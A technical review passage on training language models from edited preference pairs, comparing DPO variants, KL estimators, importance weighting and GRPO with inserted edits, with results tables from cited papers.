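As before, h is the log-ratio, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This suits near-identical pairs, where the preferred response may well become less likely. It makes no difference in the three-wording example. The edit's log-ratio there is +29.7, so the penalty is zero and the other wordings still take everything. (The greedy-response penalty in *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* has the same abbreviation. It opposes concentration on the likeliest output, and it beat three other preference methods on the two models tested.)

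Newer comparisons show that protecting likelihood can be expensive. Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback. These are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for two of them:

| Training | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2% | 18.8% |
| DPO | 23.7% | 21.7% |
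| DPO with a fine-tuning term | 20.1% | 4.1% |
| DPOP | 18.2% | 15.9% |

On reasoning and knowledge tests, however, DPO lowered Mistral's average by 2.8 points, while DPO with the fine-tuning term raised it by 3.9. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) also reports that adding a fine-tuning term roughly halved DPO's scores with Llama-3-8B. UltraFeedback's preferred responses come from a mix of models, some of them weak by current standards, so imitating them can easily make a capable chat model worse. Good edits would be better to imitate, but neither paper tested them.

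Im and colleagues also explain why DPO can improve answers while making the preferred responses less likely. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the log-probability of most tokens changed by less than 2.5 nats, but that of the most affected token in a response typically fell by about 10. A few tokens therefore account for much of the drop, and the rest of the response hardly changes.

### Weakening the push on the original

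Other remedies leave the preferred term alone and limit how much the model can gain by suppressing the rejected response. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiply the rejected log-ratio by a factor f between 0 and 1:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Shift}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,h(y_w)-f\,\beta\,h(y_l)\big)$$

They prove that, compared with a DPO step, one step with this loss changes the preferred response's log probability by an amount proportional to

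$$(1-f)\;\nabla\log\pi(y_l\mid x)^{\top}\,\nabla\log\pi(y_w\mid x)$$

The product of gradients is positive when raising the probability of one response would also raise the other's. This was true of 71% of UltraFeedback test pairs under a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, and it should be even more common for edits. However, a similar calculation showed that for 82% of pairs the weaker push would reduce the margin, and with it the model's ability to tell the two responses apart. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend a value of f close to 1.

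Bounded-DPO, the loss from *Rethinking DPO*, mixes the reference policy's probability into the rejected term. For a single pair, the paper proves that every optimum of this loss puts all the probability on the preferred response. It also proves that if the loss decreases at every step, the preferred response's probability never falls below (1 − λ) times its starting value, where λ is the trained policy's share of the mixture.

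Applying these losses to the three-wording example, with β = 0.1 and the loss again at about 0.003, gives very different results:

| Loss | Probability of the edited wording |
|---|---|
| DPO or DPOP | 8 × 10^−13 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.95 | about 10^−11 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.5 | about 0.2 |
| Bounded-DPO, λ = 0.5 | about 0.6 |

A mild shift hardly helps when the edit is this improbable, because the model can still get almost half of the margin by lowering the original's probability. Bounded-DPO prevents this. IPO would stop at a margin of 5 nats, with the original's probability at 0.11 and the edit's still below 10^−23, so the damage is limited but the model barely learns the correction.

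On an instruction-following test, Qwen2.5-7B scored 74.3 with Bounded-DPO, 73.5 with DPO plus a fine-tuning term, and 72.7 with plain DPO. Each result comes from a single run, so the ranking is tentative.

Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, weaken the push only after the rejected response has become improbable. They multiply its log-ratio by a gate,

$$g=\sigma\big(\alpha\,(s-\tau)\big)$$

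where s summarises the current token probabilities of the rejected response, τ is the threshold and α = 50 makes the transition sharp. In one version s is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, with τ = 0.10. In the other it is their tenth percentile, with τ = 0.005. The table gives the changes in log probability, in nats, after training Pythia-410M on 5,000 pairs. Cal-DPO is an older variant that pulls the implicit rewards towards fixed targets.

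| Method | Margin | Preferred responses | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 14.5 | −11.9 | −27.6 |
| DPO-Shift | 14.8 | −10.6 | −25.1 |
| IPO | 8.5 | −1.0 | −7.8 |
| Cal-DPO | 7.8 | +1.0 | −3.0 |
| Gated DPO (geometric mean) | 8.5 | +1.2 | −1.4 |

DPO has one of the largest margins and the worst side effects, so the margin is a poor measure of whether training went well. Gating made the preferred responses more likely in all eight combinations of model and data set, but Cal-DPO came close to gating here without using a gate. Ren and Sutherland's remedy, fine-tuning for longer on both responses before DPO, did not help the preferred responses, whose log-probability fell by 12.2 nats. The size of the drop also depended on the model. With LLaMA-7B, plain DPO lowered the log-probability of the preferred responses by only 0.06 nats on the same kind of data. Answer quality was tested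 on only 30 prompts, where AI judges preferred the gated models 52% to 69% of the time.

The gate would probably miss the collapse in the three-wording example. The original response's log-probability falls by about 28 nats, which lowers the geometric mean of its 200 token probabilities from 0.74 to about 0.64, still far above the threshold of 0.10. The tenth percentile would miss the collapse too, because the five affected tokens are only 2.5% of the response. A gate for edited data would have to use only the changed tokens.

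The same problem affects the remedy of Im and colleagues, which penalises any change in the total probability of the two stored responses. If a trainer held that total exactly fixed in the example, the other wordings would stay at 0.4, and at a margin of 57.6 nats the edit would reach 0.375. But to keep training stable, the method uses probabilities averaged over the length of each response. The collapse changes the total of these averaged probabilities by only about half a percent, so the penalty stays small. On ordinary data, the method raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's win rate to 25.0%, compared with 21.7% for DPO.

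*Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) treats all unlabelled responses as one "hyper response", much like the third row of the example. Its probability is one minus the total probability of the labelled responses, so training doesn't require generating any unlabelled ones. The loss compares the labelled responses with the hyper response as well as with each other. This penalises a policy for suppressing the original far below everything else, but the loss cannot distinguish good unlabelled responses from bad ones.

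### Whether the remedies improve the answers

Many of these methods clearly change the probabilities they target, but it is less clear that they improve the answers. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 20 variants of DPO, five times each, and found none significantly better than plain DPO. The best variant averaged 53.9% and plain DPO 49.8%. With so few runs and a strict correction for 20 comparisons, the test could easily miss a real gain of four points, so the result mainly rules out large, consistent improvements.

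Modifying DPO can produce large gains when plain DPO has failed outright. In *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (2026), an addition meant to suppress the rejected response while preserving the preferred one raised Mistral-7B's average over six tests from 24.3 to 36.4. With plain DPO, the model had scored 22.7%, about the same as guessing, on ARC, a science test of mostly four-option questions. The same addition changed the results of SimPO, a related method that had not failed, by only 0.01 points.

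Weakening the push on rejected responses may also hurt generalisation. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) finds that, late in training, this push affects how the model handles unfamiliar data, and suggests that it may be part of the reason DPO generalises better than fine-tuning. Displaced probability is a greater risk in mathematics, where it is likely to land on a wrong response because, as *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes, only a few are correct.

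Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, tested whether a stable preferred response is enough to protect a model's other abilities. Yuan trained Qwen3.5-4B eight times on questions about company filings, using DPO with a fine-tuning term. Each rejected response was a preferred response made worse, either by swapping in the wrong tool name or by removing numbers and dates and cutting the text short, so the pairs resemble edits in reverse. The preferred responses kept almost the same probability throughout, and over 96% of the margin came from lowering the probability of the rejected ones.

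The effect on other tasks varied widely. Accuracy fell by 0.6 points when the model extracted details from a filing, by 3.5 points when it wrote tool calls, and by 30 points when it sorted questions into five categories. The sorting task had no preference pairs, but neither did extraction, where accuracy barely fell. The experiment didn't include a run without the fine-tuning term, so it doesn't show which part of the loss caused the drops.

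Yuan's study also shows how easily a scoring problem can be mistaken for a collapse. Partway through training, extraction accuracy seemed to have dropped to 62%, but most of the "errors" were answers such as "1" where the answer key had "Item 1". After correcting for such differences, accuracy was 99%.

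## Estimating KL and importance weights on edited text

The DPO loss contains no KL average or importance weight, but several methods add one or the other during training. Song and colleagues compute their extra KL term on fresh samples, which is slow. Computing it on the stored drafts and edits would be faster, but the usual formulas assume that the policy being trained wrote the text.

### One suppressed token

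Two estimators are common. If a token has probability π under the trained policy and π_ref under the reference policy, they are

$$k_1=\ln\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}},\qquad k_3=r-1-\ln r,\qquad r=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi}$$

k1 is the log-ratio. When the trained policy draws the samples, r averages 1, so the added r − 1 cancels and both estimators average to the reverse KL. k3 is never negative and usually varies less. In the three-response example both average 0.45, with a standard deviation of 1.29 for k1 and 0.80 for k3.

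A token from a rejected original might have a probability of 0.3 under the reference policy and only 0.0001 under the current policy after training. Then r is 3,000, k1 is −8.0 and k3 is about 2,991. If responses were sampled from the current policy, the token would appear once in 10,000 draws and add 0.3 to the average k3. In a fixed data set, it appears and adds 2,991 every time the trainer reads the pair.

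k3 is a poor choice for this token even with fresh samples. If all the other tokens have gained in proportion, the exact KL at this position is 0.36 nats. The standard deviation of k3 is then 30, against 0.08 for k1. A thousand draws will miss the token nine times out of ten, and the k3 estimate is then 0.06.

PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* explains that k3 no longer estimates either KL divergence once the tokens come from another source. On stored text, it still gives a positive number that looks like a divergence. In the three-response example, averaging k3 over the reference policy's samples gives 0.09, while the forward KL is 0.21 and the reverse KL is 0.45.

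The trainer can avoid these huge values by summing over every possible next token instead of scoring only the stored one, since it has both models' probabilities for the whole vocabulary at each position. At the suppressed token's position, this sum gives 0.36. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* proposes a related way to reduce the variance and states in its abstract that the plain sampling estimate can be negative.

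The text before each position still comes from the data set, though. Tang and Munos (2025) point out in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that exact sums at each position ignore how one token changes the contexts of later ones. On an edited response, such a sum measures how much the model's predictions have changed along the editor's text, but it can't show whether the model now writes something very different when it generates its own response.

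### Right value, wrong gradient

A KL estimator can have the right average and still train the model badly. Changing the policy affects the KL by changing both the log-ratio of each response and how often the policy produces it. Software that differentiates an estimate as a loss accounts only for the change in the log-ratio.

Tang and Munos derive the gradients of these estimators for samples from the policy being trained. The gradient of k1 averages to zero, so it adds noise without restraining the policy. The gradient of k3 averages to that of the forward KL. A third estimator, k2, is half the squared log-ratio. It is a biased estimate of the reverse KL, but its gradient is correct on average.

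These are averages over the policy's own samples. A stored token involves no such averaging, and the gradient with respect to its log probability is 1 for k1, the log-ratio for k2 and 1 − r for k3. The table shows these gradients for the suppressed token and for a token from a learned edit, whose probability has risen from 0.00001 to 0.5.

| Estimator | Suppressed original: value | Suppressed original: push | Learned edit: value | Learned edit: push |
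|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −8.0 | down, 1 | 10.8 | down, 1 |
| k2 | 32 | up, 8.0 | 58.5 | down, 10.8 |
| k3 | 2,991 | up, 2,999 | 9.8 | down, 1.0 |

A k1 penalty on stored pairs would keep making both the edit and the original less likely, because k1 has no lower bound. A k3 penalty with a coefficient of 0.1 would push the suppressed token back up with a strength of 300. DPO's push at β = 0.1 never exceeds 0.1, so one such token could determine the update for a whole batch.

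k2 has no exponential and behaves much better here. For data from another policy, Tang and Munos favour penalising the squared log-ratio, because this leaves the optimal policy unchanged. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) adds that k2's gradient is also biased as an estimate of the KL gradient on such data, though generally less than that of k1 or k3. The two statements are compatible, since a penalty can have the right optimum without being a KL divergence.

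Experiments in *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) show how much the choice matters when the policy does write the text. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics. They put each estimator either in the loss, where the software differentiates it, or in the reward, where it is a fixed number subtracted from the score.

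| Estimator and place | Gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | correct | stable |
| k1 in the loss | zero on average | unstable |
| k3 in the reward | biased | collapsed |
| k3 in the loss | forward KL | stable |

Qwen2.5-7B scored higher with k1 in the reward than with k3 in the loss. The average relative gain was 19% on science questions unlike its training data and 6% on mathematics. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained more on mathematics than on science.

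None of the four set-ups gives a correct gradient when the samples come from an older policy. But Shah and colleagues found that the same two were stable when sampling lagged behind training, with the lag set to 5, 10 or 20, and that both prevented instability that occurred without a KL term. A biased estimate can therefore be useful on slightly stale samples. These experiments did not include an edit with a probability of 10^−25, so the result can't be assumed to hold for one.

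How well k3 works also depends on how far apart the policies are. When Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that stayed close to its reference policy, k3 and the correct gradient gave similar trade-offs between reward and KL. They also trained it to match a 70-billion-parameter model whose policy was far from its own, and there the correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence while k3 made little progress. The second case is more relevant to surprising edits, because learning them requires moving far from the reference policy.

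Related work on distillation shows that this mistake can severely reduce accuracy. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OPD+*, trained small models to match a teacher on text the small models wrote. With forward KL and the incomplete gradient, accuracy on tool use fell from 25% before distillation to zero. With the missing term restored, it rose to 59%.

### A product over tokens

If μ is the distribution that produced the data, the importance weight of a whole response is a product over its tokens:

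$$w(y)=\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\mu(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Small differences multiply. If each of 200 tokens is 5% more likely under π than under μ, the weight is about 17,000.

*Stable Asynchrony* uses the effective sample size to measure how many of n weighted samples really contribute:

$$\mathrm{ESS}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

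Eight responses with equal weights have an effective sample size (ESS) of 8. If seven have a weight of 1 and the eighth has a weight of 20, the ESS is about 1.8.

*RL-PLUS* (2025) proves that the variance of the weights equals the χ² divergence between the two policies. When μ is the reference policy, one plus this variance is the coverage C^π from Huang and colleagues' analysis. C^π is 4.7 for the trained policy in the three-response example, so a thousand reference samples are equivalent to about 214 from the policy itself. If the reference policy produced C once in a million draws and π still produced it 20% of the time, a million reference samples would be equivalent to about 25 from π.

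A trainer can avoid multiplying the ratios of every token in a response by weighting each token with only its own ratio. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that this lowers the variance but introduces bias, because it leaves out how likely the policy was to reach that token. In edited text, the omitted part can account for nearly all of the weight a token should get, because the unchanged words after a rare correction have ratios close to 1 even though the policy would almost never reach them. As a compromise, the paper multiplies only the ratios up to the current token.

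### No probability for the editor

For a human editor, μ is unknown, so nobody can compute the exact weight at all.

When a model wrote the text, its own probabilities can be used as the denominator of the importance weight. *Beyond Where to Look* (2026) uses a stronger model's probabilities in this way for complete solutions. The denominator is harder to compute when a model edits drafts, because its output is conditioned on a draft and an instruction. Many drafts could have led to the same final text, so the full denominator would be a sum over all of them.

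Even when the expert is a model, exact importance weights can remove the training signal from its solutions. *Can David Beat Goliath?* (2026) added four expert solutions to the reinforcement learning of a small question-answering agent. With the exact weight for each whole solution, the agent got no answers right, because early in training it gave the experts' text a probability close to zero. A constant weight of 1 worked better than either the exact weight or a separate weight for each action.

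Another workaround calculates the weight by dividing the trained model's current probability of the text by its probability before the update. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends this for text by a stronger model, but warns that it doesn't make the data on-policy. At the first update, both probabilities come from the same model, so every weight is 1 and makes no correction.

LUFFY, the method in *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (2025), sets the outside author's probability for each token to 1, so the importance ratio is the model's own probability u. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), LUFFY also omits clipping for these tokens and replaces u with u/(u + 0.1) to strengthen the signal from unlikely ones.

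The replacement makes the push on a token's log probability ten times stronger when the token has a probability of 0.00001. A token with a probability of 0.74 still gets about a thousand times as much push, down from 74,000 times, whereas fine-tuning would push both equally. A rule based on the model's own probability therefore still pushes only weakly on the words an editor had to supply.

### Reweighting preference pairs

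*WPO* applies such a rule to DPO. It multiplies each pair's loss by a weight for the preferred response and a weight for the rejected one, to approximate DPO on fresh samples.

Weighting each pair by the probability of the whole response would discard surprising edits. The 200-token original has a log probability of −60, and the version with five rare tokens has −116, so replacing an ordinary sample with that edit would make the pair's weight about 10^24 times smaller.

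Length normalisation, which averages the log probability over the tokens, gives very different weights: 0.74 for the original, 0.56 for the edit with rare tokens and 0.37 for the rewrite in a new style. The edit with rare tokens, which makes a surprising correction, keeps three quarters of the original's weight, and the harmless change of style keeps half. Normalisation stops the correction from losing most of its weight, but the weight then depends mainly on how much of the text is unusual and very little on how surprising the few corrected words are.

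Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, use a proper ratio, on the assumption that the reference policy wrote both responses:

$$w=\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

They approximate the DPO loss near the start of training as a reward for a larger margin plus a penalty on the squared margin. If the current policy writes the pairs, the penalty's gradient matches that of the reverse KL. With stored pairs, the gradients stop matching as the policy moves away from that data, and the penalty can even raise the probability of unseen text. The weights restore the match on average. The method caps w to limit the variance, but the cap adds some bias.

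They tested this on Llama-3.2-3B and got these results for general dialogue. The first column is the win rate against the data set's preferred responses, judged by GPT-4. The second is the AlpacaEval 2 win rate.

| Method | Anthropic dialogue data | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.1% | 5.8% | 5.39 |
| DPO with a fine-tuning term | 66.5% | 5.8% | 5.29 |
| χPO | 67.2% | 6.9% | 5.09 |
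| DPO with importance weights | 74.0% | 6.3% | 5.44 |

The gains are modest, but the weights clearly helped stop drift. On Reddit summaries at β = 0.01, most other methods peaked after 30% to 40% of the data and then got worse. The weighted version levelled off at a KL of about 30 nats. The best cap on the weights was about 2.7, and a higher one let a few pairs dominate.

Nguyen and colleagues attribute the stability to a fall in the average ratio during training. As the stored responses become less likely, their pairs get less weight, and training effectively stops early.

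This brake can fail on edited pairs. In the three-wording example, DPO multiplied the edit's probability by e^29.7 and divided the original's by e^27.9. These changes nearly cancel, so w is 6.25, which the cap reduces to 2.7. The pair therefore gets more weight than it did at the start, even though the model now writes neither wording. The theorem also doesn't apply to this pair, because the edit's probability should be divided by the probability that the editor would write it, which is unknown.

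Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' IPO avoids weights by fitting the margin to a fixed target. *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic* (2026) describes a similar reinforcement learning approach, in which the loss pulls the log-ratio towards a target on whatever samples are available. This removes the unstable ratio, but the stored samples still determine which responses the loss constrains.

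### Edits inserted into reinforcement learning

Edits can also be used in online training. GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, samples a group of answers to each prompt. An answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average score, divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores. GRPO assigns this advantage to every token in the answer.

If all eight answers in a group fail, their advantages are zero and the model learns nothing. Replacing one of them with a correct solution from outside the model gives that solution an advantage of about 2.5 and each of the seven failures −0.35, by the formula in *Balancing Reference Guidance and Free Generation in Trajectory Rollouts for Reasoning RL* (2026), so the whole update depends on the inserted text.

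GRPO also tracks the ratio of each token's current probability to its probability at the time of sampling. Clipping removes the learning signal once a favoured token's ratio exceeds a limit such as 1.28. This is reasonable for common tokens, but a token with a probability of 0.00001 reaches the limit at 0.0000128, when the model is still practically certain not to write it. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) derives the general result that the ratios of unlikely tokens vary more and so reach the limit more often.

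Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* while teaching models to stop reasoning once they have the answer. Their method finds the first sentence after which a checker can extract the correct answer. It tries stopping points from that sentence onward, adding a cue for the final answer at each one, until the model closes its reasoning with the same answer. It then deletes the remaining reasoning and has the model write a new final response.

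Each group has four sampled answers and four counterparts. Each counterpart is an edited version of the answer if the edit passes all checks, and a copy otherwise. An accepted edit scores 1, a correct original 0 and a wrong answer −1. If all four originals are correct and all four edits pass, the originals have an advantage of −1, which also penalizes the reasoning that led to the correct answer.

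Two changes deal with the side effects:

- Prefix masking leaves the shared opening out of the original's loss, so only the superfluous reasoning gets the negative credit.
- GClip keeps the clipped value of the ratio but lets a gradient through. With its limit of 1.1, the push on a favoured token's log probability stays at 1.1 times the advantage, however far the ratio has risen.

DPO doesn't need the first change, because tokens before the first edit have the same context in both responses and so cancel exactly in the margin.

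The table gives averages over five tests of mathematics, science and programming.

| Model | Training | Reasoning tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | None | 17,407 | 71.8% |
| | GRPO | 16,739 | 71.5% |
| | With edits | 12,545 | 72.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 13,609 | 63.6% |
| | GRPO | 13,365 | 63.2% |
| | With edits | 10,572 | 63.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | None | 14,572 | 80.8% |
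| | GRPO | 13,238 | 78.7% |
| | With edits | 10,979 | 79.8% |

The models did about a quarter less reasoning, with almost no change in accuracy. The procedure accepted edits for 87% of sampled answers, so the signal didn't depend on just a few of them.

Wei and colleagues also tested the method with one part removed at a time. With ordinary clipping in place of GClip, reasoning shortened more slowly. Without prefix masking, the model cut more of the useful reasoning before the answer than in any other test, and its accuracy later fell. The direction of each effect is more reliable than its size, because the tests used selected problems from one mathematics competition and GClip had a narrower range than ordinary clipping.

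The edits were also easy, since they were mostly deletions. The model wrote nearly all of the remaining text, and the unlikely part was a short cue. No run used a KL penalty. GClip keeps a training signal on rare tokens, but it gives up the formal limit on how far an update can move the policy, and this experiment does not show how well it would handle a person's factual corrections.

### How stale samples affect KL and entropy

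Hao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline*, measured the effect of slightly off-policy data. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with GRPO for 500 steps in two ways. The on-policy version made one update per batch of samples. The other split each batch in two and made one update on each half, so the second update used samples generated before the first.

The on-policy version stayed closer to the starting model in KL, and its outputs had higher entropy, meaning it spread its probability over more alternatives. Its loss had no KL or entropy term, while the other version's loss included a small entropy bonus.

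| Measure | Test | On-policy | Off-policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, one attempt | MATH-500 | 93.9% | 93.0% |
| | AIME 2024 | 55.4% | 53.5% |
| | AIME 2025 | 38.4% | 36.2% |
| Repeated five-word sequences | MATH-500 | 15.6% | 18.1% |
| | AIME 2024 | 19.8% | 25.7% |
| | AIME 2025 | 20.7% | 27.3% |
| Similarity between samples | MATH-500 | 61.8 | 74.5 |
| | AIME 2024 | 62.5 | 69.6 |
| | AIME 2025 | 63.8 | 70.0 |

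The on-policy model, trained on fresh samples, repeated itself less and gave more varied answers on every test. Its accuracy advantage disappeared with more attempts. On AIME 2025, it solved 62.7% of problems within 16 attempts, while the off-policy model solved 66.7%. Off-policy training also used clipping, so the age of the samples may not explain the whole difference.

We can't assume this result holds for edits, because the stale samples came from a model only one update old and were text the current model already tended to write. Text from a better author can have the opposite effect. In the LUFFY experiments, training on a stronger model's solutions first lowered performance while the model imitated them, then raised it above that of purely on-policy training. The model's entropy also remained higher.

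## Closeness to the model against quality of the edit

Researchers disagree about whether preference data should come from the model being trained or from whoever writes the best answers.

The case for the model's own samples is that they contain mistakes the model makes and improvements it can already produce. The optimal policy can adopt those improvements with only a small KL penalty, and the model can learn them through DPO before the gradient fades. Because the same model wrote both responses, they have similar tone and vocabulary, and more of the difference between them is in quality. Text by another author also contains that author's habits, which DPO training reinforces as much as the corrections.

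The case for quality is that a model trained only on its own responses can't learn from an answer it never produces. If it attempts a problem eight times and every attempt is wrong, the best of them is still wrong. The preferred responses then limit how good the model can become, and it may need text that is unfamiliar to it to improve further.

An edited pair is a compromise, because the preferred response comes from outside but keeps some of the model's text.

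### Revisions and unrelated answers

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, whose data set of GPT-4 Turbo revisions includes the answer about Paris restaurants, compared these options directly. They took 32,000 prompts from UltraFeedback and built four data sets for Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

- **Revisions:** GPT-4 Turbo revised the model's answer, and the revision was preferred to the original. They call this method Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions (CLAIR).
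- **Own samples:** The model wrote two answers and GPT-4 Turbo chose the better one.
- **Other models' answers:** These were UltraFeedback's existing pairs. Models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct had written about 80% of the preferred responses.
- **Unrelated stronger answers:** GPT-4 Turbo answered the prompt from scratch, and its answer was preferred to the model's own.

After filtering, each set had 29,000 to 32,000 pairs. The researchers trained the model on each set with five objectives, for 18 passes through the data, and tested it after every pass. Their main test was MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. Before training, the model scored 41.45% on the June 2024 version and 40.5% on the August version. The table shows the best gain in percentage points on each version, June first.

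| Objective | Revisions | Own samples | Other models' answers | Unrelated stronger answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.55 / 5.05 | 4.00 / 5.20 | 1.10 / 4.30 | −5.00 / −3.10 |
| Paired KTO | 2.15 / 4.65 | 2.45 / 5.05 | −1.00 / 4.05 | −1.20 / 2.25 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.65 / 2.70 | 0.65 / 4.20 | −1.95 / 2.85 | 2.45 / 5.05 |
| APO-zero | 7.65 / 5.95 | 4.65 / 5.35 | 0.80 / 4.65 | −1.70 / −4.85 |
| APO-down | −1.05 / −1.20 | 3.65 / 4.25 | 2.70 / 4.80 | −6.50 / 1.65 |

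The paper introduces the APO-zero and APO-down losses. Paired KTO is a version of Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, which pushes the preferred response's implicit reward above a threshold based on the KL divergence.

The clearest result is that DPO worked better when the preferred responses were revisions than when they were unrelated answers. In both sets, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the preferred response and the model wrote the rejected one. DPO made the model worse on both versions of the test when it used unrelated answers, but never did so at its best checkpoint when it used revisions. Fine-tuning on the unrelated answers helped, so the text itself wasn't bad. But those answers differed from the originals in many ways that had nothing to do with quality, which made them a poor source of contrasts.

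The comparison between revisions and the model's own samples is less certain. With DPO, the model's own samples were 3.45 points ahead on the June version and only 0.15 ahead on the August version. With APO-zero, revisions were ahead by 3.0 and 0.6 points respectively. One score on the 988 June questions has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and picking the best of 18 checkpoints inflates every gain. Revisions with APO-zero also had the largest average gain over all checkpoints, at 2.93 points on the June version and 4.39 on the August version.

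The record gain of 7.65 points closed 45% of the gap to GPT-4 Turbo, but it was uneven. Accuracy on trivia questions rose from 34.3% to 49.2%, which accounts for about 4 of those points, while accuracy on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, fell from 43.7% to 39.0%. Minimal revisions seem unlikely to have taught the model so many new facts, so part of the gain may come from a change in how it answers.

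The June fine-tuning results need some caution because at least one of the numbers must be wrong. The entries for revisions and own samples are identical, including their averages and standard deviations, and the best result for other models' answers is lower than their average.

### Losses that set a direction

DPO controls only the margin. Anchored Preference Optimization (APO) also specifies which way each response should move. APO-zero raises the preferred response and lowers the rejected one:

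$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{zero}}=-\sigma\big(\beta h(y_w)\big)+\sigma\big(\beta h(y_l)\big)$$

Each response has its own term, so lowering the probability of the original can't satisfy the term for the edit. The gradient on a response is proportional to σ(βh)(1 − σ(βh)), which is largest at the start of training and shrinks as that response's log-ratio moves away from zero.

This matters for surprising edits. In the three-wording example with β = 0.1, if the edited wording has gained 28.8 nats and the original has lost 28.8, DPO's push is at 0.6% of its initial strength, while APO-zero's push on the edit is still at 20%. With equal step sizes, APO-zero would need less than a hundredth as many updates as DPO to make the edit as common as the other wordings.

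APO-down is for data in which even the preferred responses are worse than what the model already writes:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{down}}=\sigma\big(\beta h(y_w)\big)-\sigma\big(\beta h(y_w)-\beta h(y_l)\big)$$

The first term lowers the probability of the preferred response, and the second widens its margin over the rejected one. At the first step, their effects on the preferred response cancel. As the margin grows, the second term weakens, and the preferred response becomes less likely.

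This can be useful when the preferred answers are worse than the model's own. Suppose the preferred answers deserve 8 out of 10, the rejected ones 6, and the model's usual answers 9. The labels are correct, but imitating the preferred answers would make the model worse. The results fit this reasoning. APO-down was the best objective for other models' answers, which were mostly weaker than the model's own, and harmful on GPT-4 Turbo's revisions.

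D'Oosterlinck and colleagues also tracked the likelihood of 100 held-out pairs from each data set. DPO's implicit rewards first rose like those of APO-zero, then fell towards those of APO-down. After training on the revisions, the margin was positive, but the originals were still more likely than the revisions. The model's large gain with APO-zero therefore did not depend on making the revisions more likely than the originals.

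The likelihood curves for revisions and for unrelated stronger answers looked very similar, although one data set helped and the other did harm. A developer who watched only these curves would have missed the difference.

The data sets ranked differently on a second benchmark, AlpacaEval 2. Training on the model's own samples with APO-down raised the length-adjusted win rate the most, by 7.63 points. Fine-tuning on unrelated stronger answers raised it by 6.99 points, and training on revisions with APO-zero raised it by 5.08. AlpacaEval 2 uses GPT-4 as a judge and has no known answers to check against.

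Its length adjustment may also have failed for the fine-tuned model, whose answers had grown by 1,883 characters on average. If a model never writes short answers, the adjustment has to extrapolate how good they would be. But this doesn't explain why training on the model's own samples beat training on revisions, because those two models' answers had grown by similar amounts, 386 and 520 characters. Training on revisions therefore led to more correct answers to factual questions, but training on the model's own samples led to higher scores from an AI judge.

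### Reference solutions in mathematics

Developers often pair a model's wrong solution to a mathematics problem with the correct solution from the data set. As in an edited pair, the model wrote only the rejected response, but the correct solution was written independently of it. In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024) tested this design and three alternatives. The title refers to three problems they attribute to DPO: a drastic drop in the rejected response's probability, degradation into merely suppressing that response, and dispersion of probability to unseen responses.

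They trained two Baichuan2 models, with 13 and 33 billion parameters, on problems from the MATH data set. For the model-written pairs, the 33B model produced eight solutions per problem and GPT-4 chose the best and worst. In other pairs, the preferred solution came from the data set or the rejected one came from Qwen-7B, a weaker model. The table shows how often GPT-4 gave a solution full marks. SuperCLUE-Math is a test whose problems were not used in training.

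| Preferred | Rejected | 13B, MATH | 13B, SuperCLUE-Math | 33B, MATH | 33B, SuperCLUE-Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | No training | 6.0% | 46.3% | 25.7% | 79.5% |
| 33B model | 33B model | 7.9% | 52.8% | 29.9% | 80.2% |
| Data set | 33B model | 4.8% | 47.9% | 29.2% | 72.2% |
| 33B model | Qwen-7B | 4.3% | 41.2% | 28.2% | 74.8% |
| Data set | Qwen-7B | 3.2% | 39.5% | 28.6% | 80.2% |

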